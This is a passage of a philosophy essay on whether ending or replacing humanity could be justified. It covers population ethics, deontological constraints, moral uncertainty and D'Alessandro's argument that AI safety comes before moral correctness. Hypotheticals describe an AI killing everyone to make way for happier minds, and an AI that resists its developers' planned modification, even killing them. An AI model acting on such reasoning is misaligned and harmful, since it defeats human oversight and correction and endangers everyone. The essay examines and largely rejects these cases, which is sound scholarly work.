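Billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too young. Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the key difference from extinction seems to be that other people will outlive them, and asks why this matters. Some philosophers answer that the future could contain an enormous number of flourishing lives. Others think humanity is already valuable and that we should conserve it.

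Frick compares these two answers. On the conserving view, humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. We respond properly to this value by sustaining humanity, not by producing as many humans as possible. Similarly, someone who loves the Welsh language wants people to keep speaking it but doesn't need a trillion speakers. The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought we have reason to keep existing valuable things even when we could replace them with something better. For example, a village might keep its old church even though an architect has offered to build a finer one in its place.

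A conserver can therefore grant that our successors would be happier and still want humanity to survive. How much happiness she should be willing to give up for this is a separate question. The village, for example, might accept the offer if the old church were falling down and the new one would also house a hospital.

This view makes dying out a loss, but it doesn't follow that people have to prevent it. Parents who value the family farm can be sad that none of their children wants it, but that doesn't give them the right to force one of them to take it over. The view also doesn't explain on its own why killing is wrong. If an AI killed everyone alive and raised a new generation from frozen embryos, humanity would survive, but the AI would have murdered 8 billion people. Anyone who wants to condemn those murders also has to appeal to rights or something like them.

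It isn't clear what has to survive for humanity to survive, and Frick leaves the question open. *‘Humanity’* suggests that most people, when pressed, seem to mean something more like a corporate body, separate from its members, than just all living humans. A football club can replace all its players and remain the same club, so perhaps humanity could survive if machines gradually replaced all its members.

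### Bernard Williams's aliens

In *The Human Prejudice*, Williams (2006) gives a different reason for taking humanity's side. He thinks there is no cosmic standpoint from which humans are important or unimportant. We matter to ourselves, and when we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we don't need to know anything else about them before sending help.

Critics call favoring human beings a prejudice like racism. Diamond (2018), in *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice*, describes Williams's essay as a criticism of that comparison. Williams says that when racists had to defend themselves, they went beyond "he's black" and made up false claims about other people's intelligence or morals. We don't rely on such claims when we say "it's a human being".

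Williams also considers the ideal observer, an imaginary figure who takes on all the world's suffering equally and whom some utilitarians use as a guide to impartial thinking. He thinks that taking on all that suffering for even a few seconds would be unendurable, and that if we let it guide our actions, we would destroy the planet if we could. He concludes that the model has morality backwards, since our concern for animals and strangers makes sense only as part of a human life. But he makes the point too easily, because his observer takes on only suffering, and one who also felt every pleasure might want to keep the planet.

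Williams then imagines that benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens arrive. They know our history and understand that our prejudices will never change. They conclude that this part of the universe won't get better until they remove us. Williams argues that people who think morality consists of principles any rational being could share might have to agree with the aliens. If these people hesitated, they couldn't be sure that their hesitation wasn't just another self-serving prejudice. Williams doesn't say the aliens would be right. He thinks the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

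This is a consistent answer to the argument for removing us. Someone who is loyal to humanity can accept everything the aliens know about us and still fight back. But while loyalty explains why humans should resist, it doesn't explain why the aliens should stop. They may have loyalties of their own, and Williams doesn't claim that ours should move them. He also admits that loyalty to a group often comes with lies and violence. To explain why the aliens would be wrong to kill us, we would have to go back to rights, dignity or what people could reasonably reject, ideas the aliens could understand as well as we can.

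### Virtue and care

Virtue ethicists ask what a person of good character would do. It's hard to imagine a just, kind and humble person killing everyone on Earth because she had calculated that it was for the best. Dying out is harder to judge, because people might stop having children out of compassion, despair or laziness, and a virtue ethicist could judge each motive differently. D'Alessandro notes that no widely accepted version of virtue ethics gives straightforward answers to questions about catastrophes.

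Care ethicists start from our relationships with particular people who need us. A father wouldn't want to replace his son with a happier child. Their view counts strongly against killing people or replacing them, and it gives us a reason to worry about who would nurse the last generation. But it's unclear how much we owe to people who will never exist, since nobody has a relationship with them, or how care for our families compares with care for the animals we eat.

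### Why not kill one to prevent five killings?

All the theories that rely on constraints face a puzzle called the paradox of deontology, which Scheffler discussed in 1982. Suppose five murderers are each about to kill someone, and you can stop them only by killing an innocent bystander. Most deontologists think you mustn't. The puzzle is why, if killing is so terrible, it would be wrong to kill one person so that fewer people are killed overall.

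Around 400,000 people are murdered every year. At that rate, humans would murder 8 billion people, roughly the current population, in 20,000 years. If humanity would otherwise carry on as it is for longer than that, killing everyone today would be the way to minimize murders.

The usual answer is that constraints are agent-relative, which means that they give each person a different aim. Let *n*₁, *n*₂ and so on be the number of people that each agent kills. The aim that produces the paradox is the same for everybody:

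Keep *n*₁ + *n*₂ + *n*₃ + … as low as possible.

An agent-relative rule tells each agent *i*:

Keep *n*ᵢ at 0.

If you refuse to kill the bystander, there are five killings, none of them by you, whereas if you kill him there is only one, committed by you. Refusing is consistent with the rule against killing, because you would break the rule by killing him. Many ordinary duties work this way. Parents should feed their own children, and nobody thinks a mother should let hers go hungry because this would somehow cause two other mothers to feed theirs.

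Richard Chappell objects that if we take constraints seriously, we should at least prefer that fewer people break them. A deontologist can agree and still refuse to break a constraint to bring that about, just as a referee can want her home town to win and still refuse to award it a penalty it doesn't deserve. Hoping for a result that one isn't allowed to bring about is somewhat uncomfortable, but it isn't inconsistent. D'Alessandro adds that an AI with such a preference would probably look for permitted ways to make humans follow its rules, which is harmless if the rule is "don't murder" but more worrying if it is "don't have children".

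The agent-relative answer also depends on who counts as the same agent. D'Alessandro imagines an AI that thinks creating people is wrong and expects its developers to replace it with a modified version that will help them create people. It might regard the new version as its future self. If you knew that brain surgery would turn you into a murderous sadist, you would probably feel a special responsibility to prevent that person's crimes. Similarly, the AI might think it should stop the developers, and if it also believed in breaking a rule now to avoid breaking it more often later, it might kill them. But it could reach this conclusion only because it already thought creating people was seriously wrong. An AI whose only rule was "never kill" would have no reason to object to humans having children, and it would have a reason to stop anyone from turning it into a killer.

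### How much would it take?

Moderate deontologists think the constraint against killing can be broken once enough lives are at stake. If the threshold is a million lives saved for each person killed, killing 8 billion people would require saving 8 quadrillion. An AI that killed everyone wouldn't save any humans, because there would be none left. The successors in the replacement case don't need saving, because they don't exist yet.

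The remaining case is animals. If people kill about 80 billion farm animals a year, that is ten for every person alive. Even if a chicken's death counted as much as a human's, this would have to continue for 100,000 years to reach a threshold of a million animals per person. But at a threshold of a thousand, a century would be enough. So someone with a low threshold who gives animals equal weight, and who is certain that nothing else would ever stop the farming, might have to allow killing humanity. She could consistently avoid this by raising the threshold, giving animals less weight, or denying that preventing an animal's birth is a way of saving it.

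Any threshold will look arbitrary, because it's hard to believe that 999,999 lives aren't enough but a million are. A threshold could still exist, just as baldness exists even though it's hard to say exactly how many hairs a man can lose before he is bald.

### Absolute rules and small risks

Someone who doesn't want any threshold could say that killing is always wrong. But nearly every act might kill someone, as the discussion of the continuity axiom showed. She could allow acts whose risk of killing is below some limit, such as 1 in 1,000, which would permit ordinary acts like leaving the house but raise other problems.

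D'Alessandro points out that a limit on harm doesn't help an agent choose between two acts that both exceed it. If she must cause either a thousand deaths or human extinction, the rule forbids both and doesn't rank them. She needs a further principle, such as "when you can't avoid breaking the rule, do the least harm".

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith have pressed a different difficulty, about combining acts. Suppose each of three car journeys has a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing a pedestrian. Every journey is within the limit, but the chance of killing someone on at least one of them is:

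1 − (1 − 1/2,000)³ ≈ 0.0015, or about 1 in 667

The combined risk of the three journeys is above the limit, so the rule seems to allow each journey but forbid making all three. She could apply the rule to whole plans instead of single acts, but then a careful driver who lives long enough will have to stop driving. D'Alessandro reports that no theory of absolute rules under risk has gained wide acceptance.

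These are serious problems for anyone who wants to live by such rules or build them into an AI, but they don't give a defender of the rules a reason to kill humanity. In the killing and replacement cases, the AI intends to kill everyone and is sure to succeed, so it breaks the rule wherever the limit on risk is set. The difficulty is with risky projects such as building powerful AI, which might kill everyone or might save a great many people. A sensible absolutist could object to a 1 in 100 chance of extinction and still be unsure about a 1 in a billion chance.

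### If numbers don't count

The philosopher John Taurek thought that deaths don't add up in a way that matters morally, because when ten people die, each suffers only her own death. In his view, if you can save either one stranger or five, you might as well toss a coin.

D'Alessandro finds it alarming that, on a view like Taurek's, human extinction needn't be worse than a single death. Some philosophers who share Taurek's starting point would use a weighted lottery, which gives larger groups a better chance. Suppose an AI has to choose between a disaster that kills all 8 billion people and one that kills half of them. The chances of avoiding each disaster are weighted by its death toll, 8 to 4, so the AI would choose extinction with a probability of one in three. Others would save the larger number, because each extra person matters. D'Alessandro replies that an AI still wouldn't know how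 to weigh human lives against a quite different goal.

He is right that nobody should put an AI that tosses coins in charge of preventing disasters. But Taurek was writing about whom to save, and someone who agrees with him can still think it wrong to kill. She also has an unusually direct answer to the case for ending humanity. That case weighs our lives against the total suffering of billions of humans and animals, or the total happiness of trillions of successors. If suffering and happiness don't add up across different beings, those totals don't exist.

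## When a theory endorses extinction, should one accept the conclusion or reject the theory?

Either choice can be consistent. Which is more reasonable depends on whether someone has better grounds for believing the theory or for believing that its conclusion is wrong. Take these three claims:

1. The right act is always the one that produces the most wellbeing in total.
2. Killing everyone and replacing them with happier minds would produce the most wellbeing in total.
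3. Killing everyone is wrong.

Utilitarianism, the claim that killing and replacing everyone would raise total wellbeing, and the judgement that killing everyone is wrong can't all be true. A convinced utilitarian who is sure that replacement would raise the total will give up the judgement about killing, which philosophers call "biting the bullet". Someone who is surer that the killing is wrong can instead conclude that the theory is false. Someone who doubts that replacement would raise the total can keep both the theory and the judgement. But many people think killing everyone would be wrong even if it did raise the total, and they have to reject the theory whatever the facts are.

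The conflict also limits how confident a person can be in the three claims. At least one of them is false, so her confidence in them can total at most 200%. Suppose she is 60% sure of the theory, 90% sure of the facts and 99% sure that the killing is wrong. That adds up to 249%, so she has to lower her confidence by at least 49 points in total, in any of the three. For example, she could lower her confidence in the facts to 30%, which brings the total to 189%, and keep the other two unchanged.

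### Adding people to a good world

Population ethics, which compares outcomes that contain different people, is full of conflicts like this. The most famous is Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox. A compact version needs only three worlds:

| World | Who lives there | Total wellbeing, in billions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion people at 80 | 800 | 80 |
| A+ | The same 10 billion at 80, and 990 billion others at 1 | 1,790 | 1.79 |
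| Z | 1,000 billion people at 2 | 2,000 | 2 |

A life at 1 or 2 is barely worth living. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, borrows Parfit's picture of people who eat potatoes and listen to Muzak. The argument runs like this:

1. A+ isn't worse than A. It only adds people whose lives are worth living, and it harms nobody.
2. Z is better than A+. It has the same number of people, a higher average and perfect equality.
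3. If A were better than Z, it would be better than A+ too, by transitivity, and we have just denied that.
4. So A isn't better than Z.

Now suppose the extra people in A+ also make the original 10 billion slightly happier, at 81. A+ then seems better than A, and Z is still better than A+, so Z is better than A. Parfit called this kind of result the "Repugnant Conclusion".

Total utilitarians are already committed to the conclusion, but the paradox affects other people too. As *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013) points out, most of us think we have some duty to make the world better, at least when this violates nobody's rights and requires little sacrifice. We therefore need to know which worlds are better.

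Some philosophers accept that Z is better. Parfit told Arrhenius that he doubted the principle behind the first step when the extra people's lives are only just worth living. Both responses are consistent, but neither settles whether we may kill anyone, because nobody dies in any of these worlds.

### Six conditions that can't all hold

Arrhenius proved a more general result about rankings of populations that depend only on wellbeing. He showed that no such ranking can meet all six of these conditions:

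| Condition | What it requires | A view that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | If two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than anyone in the other, it is better | None in common use |
| Addition | If adding people who are worse off than everyone else is bad, adding more people who are worse off still is at least as bad | None in common use |
| Limited priority | For some number *n*, adding *n* very happy people and one slightly bad life is at least as good as adding *n* + 1 barely good lives | Judging a population only by its worst-off member |
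| No Repugnant Conclusion | Some very happy population is at least as good as any number of barely good lives | Total utilitarianism |
| No Sadistic Conclusion | Adding bad lives is never better than adding good ones | Average and critical-level utilitarianism |
| No Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion | An equal population is never worse than an unequal one of the same size with a lower average | Counting each extra good life for less than the last, starting from the happiest |

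Critical-level utilitarianism shows how a theory can avoid one unwelcome result but produce another. With a critical level of 20, adding ten people with welfare of 15 changes the value of the world by 10 × (15 − 20) = −50. Adding one person with welfare of −10, whose life is worse than nothing, changes it by −10 − 20 = −30. The theory therefore implies that it is better to create the one miserable person than the ten people who would be glad to be alive.

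Arrhenius's proof goes round in a circle. To follow it with small numbers, suppose that ten people at 100 are at least as good as any number of barely good lives, and that ten is also a large enough *n* for limited priority. (Anyone who thinks ten is too few can use ten billion and enlarge the crowds.) Consider five worlds:

| World | Who lives there |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 people at 100, and 2,010 at 3 |
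| 2 | 2,020 people at 2 |
| 3 | 20 people at 100, and 2,000 at 1 |
| 4 | 20 people at 100, and one at −1 |
| 5 | 10 people at 100, and 11 at 4 |

The conditions rank them as follows:

- World 1 is better than World 2, because everyone in it is better off.
- World 2 is at least as good as World 3, because it is equal and its average is 2 rather than 1.98.
- World 3 is at least as good as World 4, because it adds good lives to the 20 happy ones and World 4 adds a bad one.
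- World 4 is at least as good as World 5, by limited priority.
- World 5 is at least as good as World 1.

The last comparison is that World 5 is no worse than World 1. Ten happy people on their own are at least as good as 2,020 people at 4, who are at least as good as World 1, where the average is about 3.5. So World 1 is no better than the ten people on their own. If World 5 were worse than World 1, adding its 11 people to those ten would therefore be bad. Adding the 2,010 people in World 1, who are even worse off, would then be at least as bad. That would make World 1 no better than World 5, which contradicts the assumption. Together, the five comparisons imply that World 1 is better than itself.

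One way to avoid Arrhenius's result is to deny that we can always compare two populations. He grants that his proof needs to assume that we can, but he doubts that anyone who cares only about wellbeing could explain why two populations should be incomparable. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011), he later proved another theorem that replaces the ban on the Repugnant Conclusion with a weaker condition.

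Knutsson thinks population ethics has at least one satisfactory theory, and that people disagree about this mainly because they start from different judgements. For example, limited priority assumes that enough happiness for some people can make up for another person's misery. People who don't believe this won't mind a theory that rejects limited priority.

When critics reject total utilitarianism simply because it has one implausible implication, total utilitarians can fairly reply, citing the theorem, that every rival theory has one too. But the theorem doesn't show that total utilitarianism is true, because dropping any of the six conditions removes the contradiction. "Killing everyone is wrong" isn't one of those conditions, so a person can keep that judgement whichever condition she drops.

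### How reflective equilibrium handles the conflict

Most moral philosophers use reflective equilibrium to decide what to give up, adjusting their principles and judgements until they fit together. John Rawls, who proposed the method, wanted people to begin with "considered" judgements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person makes these when she is reasonably well informed, isn't upset or frightened, and doesn't stand to gain or lose from the answer. She then looks at as many principles, arguments and relevant scientific theories as she can. Any judgement may change, and Rawls regarded even his firmest convictions as "provisional fixed points".

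Suppose a doctor accepts total utilitarianism because it explains why she should relieve strangers' pain, and then realises that it could require her to kill everyone. She can look for another principle that explains the same duty but forbids the killing, such as "Relieve suffering when you can do so without violating anyone's rights." She then has to test this principle on other cases, such as killing one person to save a million. If it does badly, she may return to utilitarianism or try a third principle.

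Rawls's requirement that people have no stake in the answer is hard to meet here, because every human would lose a great deal if killing humanity were right. The doctor can avoid this problem by imagining instead that a peaceful species on a distant planet, which no human will ever visit, is killed and replaced by happier minds. If she still thinks the killing would be wrong, her judgement isn't just self-interest.

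Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath object that this method can lead to monstrous results. Someone might judge, calmly and confidently, that people are morally required to kill at random. Under the usual version of the method, this counts as a considered judgement, and that person could then revise their other beliefs to fit it.

T. M. Scanlon, the contractualist, replies that we can agree that someone has followed the method conscientiously without accepting that his conclusions are justified, and we can still look for where he went wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such a person to a scientist who follows every procedure but refuses to question creationism. The comparison is only partly reassuring. Fossils are evidence against creationism whatever the scientist believes, but critics of the random killer seem to have only moral judgements that he doesn't share.

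Kelly and McGrath's objection therefore seems right about coherence alone. It means someone who wants humanity to end can't show she is right by pointing out that her beliefs fit together. The same goes for people who want humanity to survive, so both need a reason to trust the judgements they started with.

### Is horror at extinction evidence?

Most people give their horror at the idea of killing everyone more weight here than any other judgement. In an essay for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks counts it against utilitarianism that most people would find its recommendations appalling.

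The comparison with slave owners in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* shows that disliking a conclusion doesn't refute it. But slave owners made money from slavery, and many believed false things about the people they enslaved, so their judgements fail Rawls's tests. Having a stake in the answer doesn't always make someone wrong. Enslaved people had an enormous stake in abolition, and they were right about it. People who object to an AI killing them are in a position more like that of enslaved people than of owners. When humans decide what they may do to pigs, though, they are more like the owners, so most people's comfort with eating pigs is poor evidence that it is right.

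Singer has a different reason for distrusting strong reactions. Many people would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, but wouldn't push a man in front of it to save the five. Singer thinks that pushing disturbs us more because our ancestors could kill each other by hand but not by pulling a switch, and that this difference has no moral importance. Our horror at extinction might similarly come from an evolved fear of death. But evolution also made us dislike pain, and no utilitarian concludes that pain therefore isn't bad. To dismiss the horror because it evolved, a utilitarian has to explain why we should trust one evolved response and not the other.

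Wording can influence our judgements too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study in which the order and framing of cases affected professional philosophers' judgements, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. People may react differently to "killing everyone" and "making way for happier minds", so they should check whether they reach the same judgement under both descriptions. I expect the judgement that it's wrong to kill people who want to live to pass this check easily.

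The judgement that a world of happier minds would be worse than ours seems less secure, because it is much less convincing if nobody has to die to create that world.

### Acting without knowing which theory is true

Someone can reflect for years, remain unsure, and still have to act. Suppose she has 10% credence in a theory on which human extinction would be worth +10<sup>12</sup>, because happier minds would follow, and 90% credence in one on which it would be worth −10<sup>9</sup>. Survival is worth 0 on both. The best-known rule for such cases is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, where an option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the moral reasons for it. For extinction this gives:

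0.1 × 10<sup>12</sup> − 0.9 × 10<sup>9</sup> = 99.1 billion

So she ought to bring about extinction, although she is 90% sure it would be terrible. She would have to do the same at any credence above 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%.

The rule can seem sensible when less is at stake. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, imagines someone who could tell a lie to avoid a trivial awkwardness. She has one-third credence in Kant's ethics and two-thirds in utilitarianism:

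| | Kant's ethics | Utilitarianism | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Lie | −100 | 2 | −32 |

Someone unsure whether Kant was right about lying should tell the truth, because lying would be a serious wrong if he was right and would do hardly any good if he wasn't. But if she gives the same weight to the stakes in the extinction case, a theory she thinks is probably false will determine what she should do. Philosophers call this "fanaticism". It resembles handing your wallet to a mugger because he promises an astronomical reward and you can't be certain he's lying.

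Many people conclude that the rule is at fault. The rule also breaks down if someone gives any credence to both a theory on which extinction is infinitely good and one on which it is infinitely bad, because the credence-weighted sum is then undefined.

The obvious repair is to limit how large the numbers can get. Baker replies that some theories have no such limit. For a total utilitarian, each happy life adds as much value as the one before, so a capped version would be a different theory. Another repair is to rescale the theories so that their values are equally spread out. If extinction is worth +1 on one theory and −1 on the other, its expected value is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so she should let humanity live. Baker objects that the rule then loses its sensitivity to how much is at stake, which was its main attraction in the case of the lie.

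The answer also depends on how we compare the stakes of the two theories, as it does with Shulman and Bostrom's reserve for humans. In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) raises the further problem that many moral theories deny that we should always maximise expected utility.

A simpler rule, known as My Favourite Theory, is to follow whichever theory you find most credible. Here it protects humanity, but the result depends on how we count theories. If her 90% is split evenly among ten theories that condemn extinction for slightly different reasons, each gets 9%, and her favourite becomes the 10% theory that recommends extinction. Gustafsson adds in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that the rule can lead someone through a series of choices that is worse in expectation than an available alternative, according to every theory she takes seriously.

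Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, suggest that a person unsure which moral theory is right imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. Suppose she has 90% credence in theories that oppose extinction and 10% in theories that endorse it. If the delegates simply voted, extinction would lose by 90 to 10, however much value it would have according to the theories that endorse it.

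Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, also treat theories as parties that must reach an agreement. In one of their cases, Jane is torn equally between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism and wants to give away her savings. A fertility programme would lead to two more births and a contraception programme to two fewer, so the effects of splitting the money between them would cancel out. Kaczmarek and colleagues think she should give everything to malaria nets, which have some value under both theories. Someone torn over humanity's future might find a similar compromise, such as keeping humanity alive and creating happy digital minds elsewhere.

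Bargaining and voting protect humanity from a theory that someone thinks is probably false, but they offer much less protection if she is 90% sure that humanity ought to end.

### Safety before moral correctness

D’Alessandro thinks that when moral correctness and safety conflict, and the possible harm is catastrophic, we should choose an AI that is safe over one that is moral. He gives four reasons:

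- We can usually undo a safety measure, but we can't undo extinction. We should at least wait until we have removed as much of our moral uncertainty as possible.
- What is morally best may not be best overall. We might have strong non-moral reasons to survive, such as our long-term plans, the value of diversity, or the fact that humanity's continued existence makes a great story.
- Moral realism may be false, in which case moral rules may have only the force of strong social conventions. Our self-interested reasons to protect humanity's future would remain.
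- Loyalty to humanity may itself be a moral reason to resist, as Williams thought.

The argument from irreversibility is the most convincing, partly because so much has to go right before we could trust an AI that wanted to end humanity. D'Alessandro points out that we would have to choose the correct moral rules and train the AI to follow them reliably. The AI would then have to apply them correctly, and approximate them well when it couldn't apply them directly. If each of these four conditions is 90% likely to hold and they are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.9<sup>4</sup>, about 66%. An AI's conclusion that we should die is therefore at least as good a reason to doubt the AI as to doubt our own judgement. But this argument gets weaker as our uncertainty shrinks.

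The appeal to non-moral reasons is harder to accept. A slave owner could have complained that abolition would ruin his long-term plans, and few people now would think that excused him. D'Alessandro could answer that losing every human life is a far greater loss than losing a plantation, but the size of that loss looks like a moral reason.

The argument from anti-realism assumes that we can have self-interested reasons even if there are no moral ones. Someone who doubts that there are facts about what we morally ought to do may also doubt that there are facts about what is in our interest. Most of us would still want to live, though, and that may be reason enough to build AI that doesn't kill us.

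D'Alessandro doesn't think safety should always come before morality. An AI that killed five people to perfect a technology that would dramatically improve human life would be unsafe by many reasonable standards, but he leaves open whether we should build such an AI.
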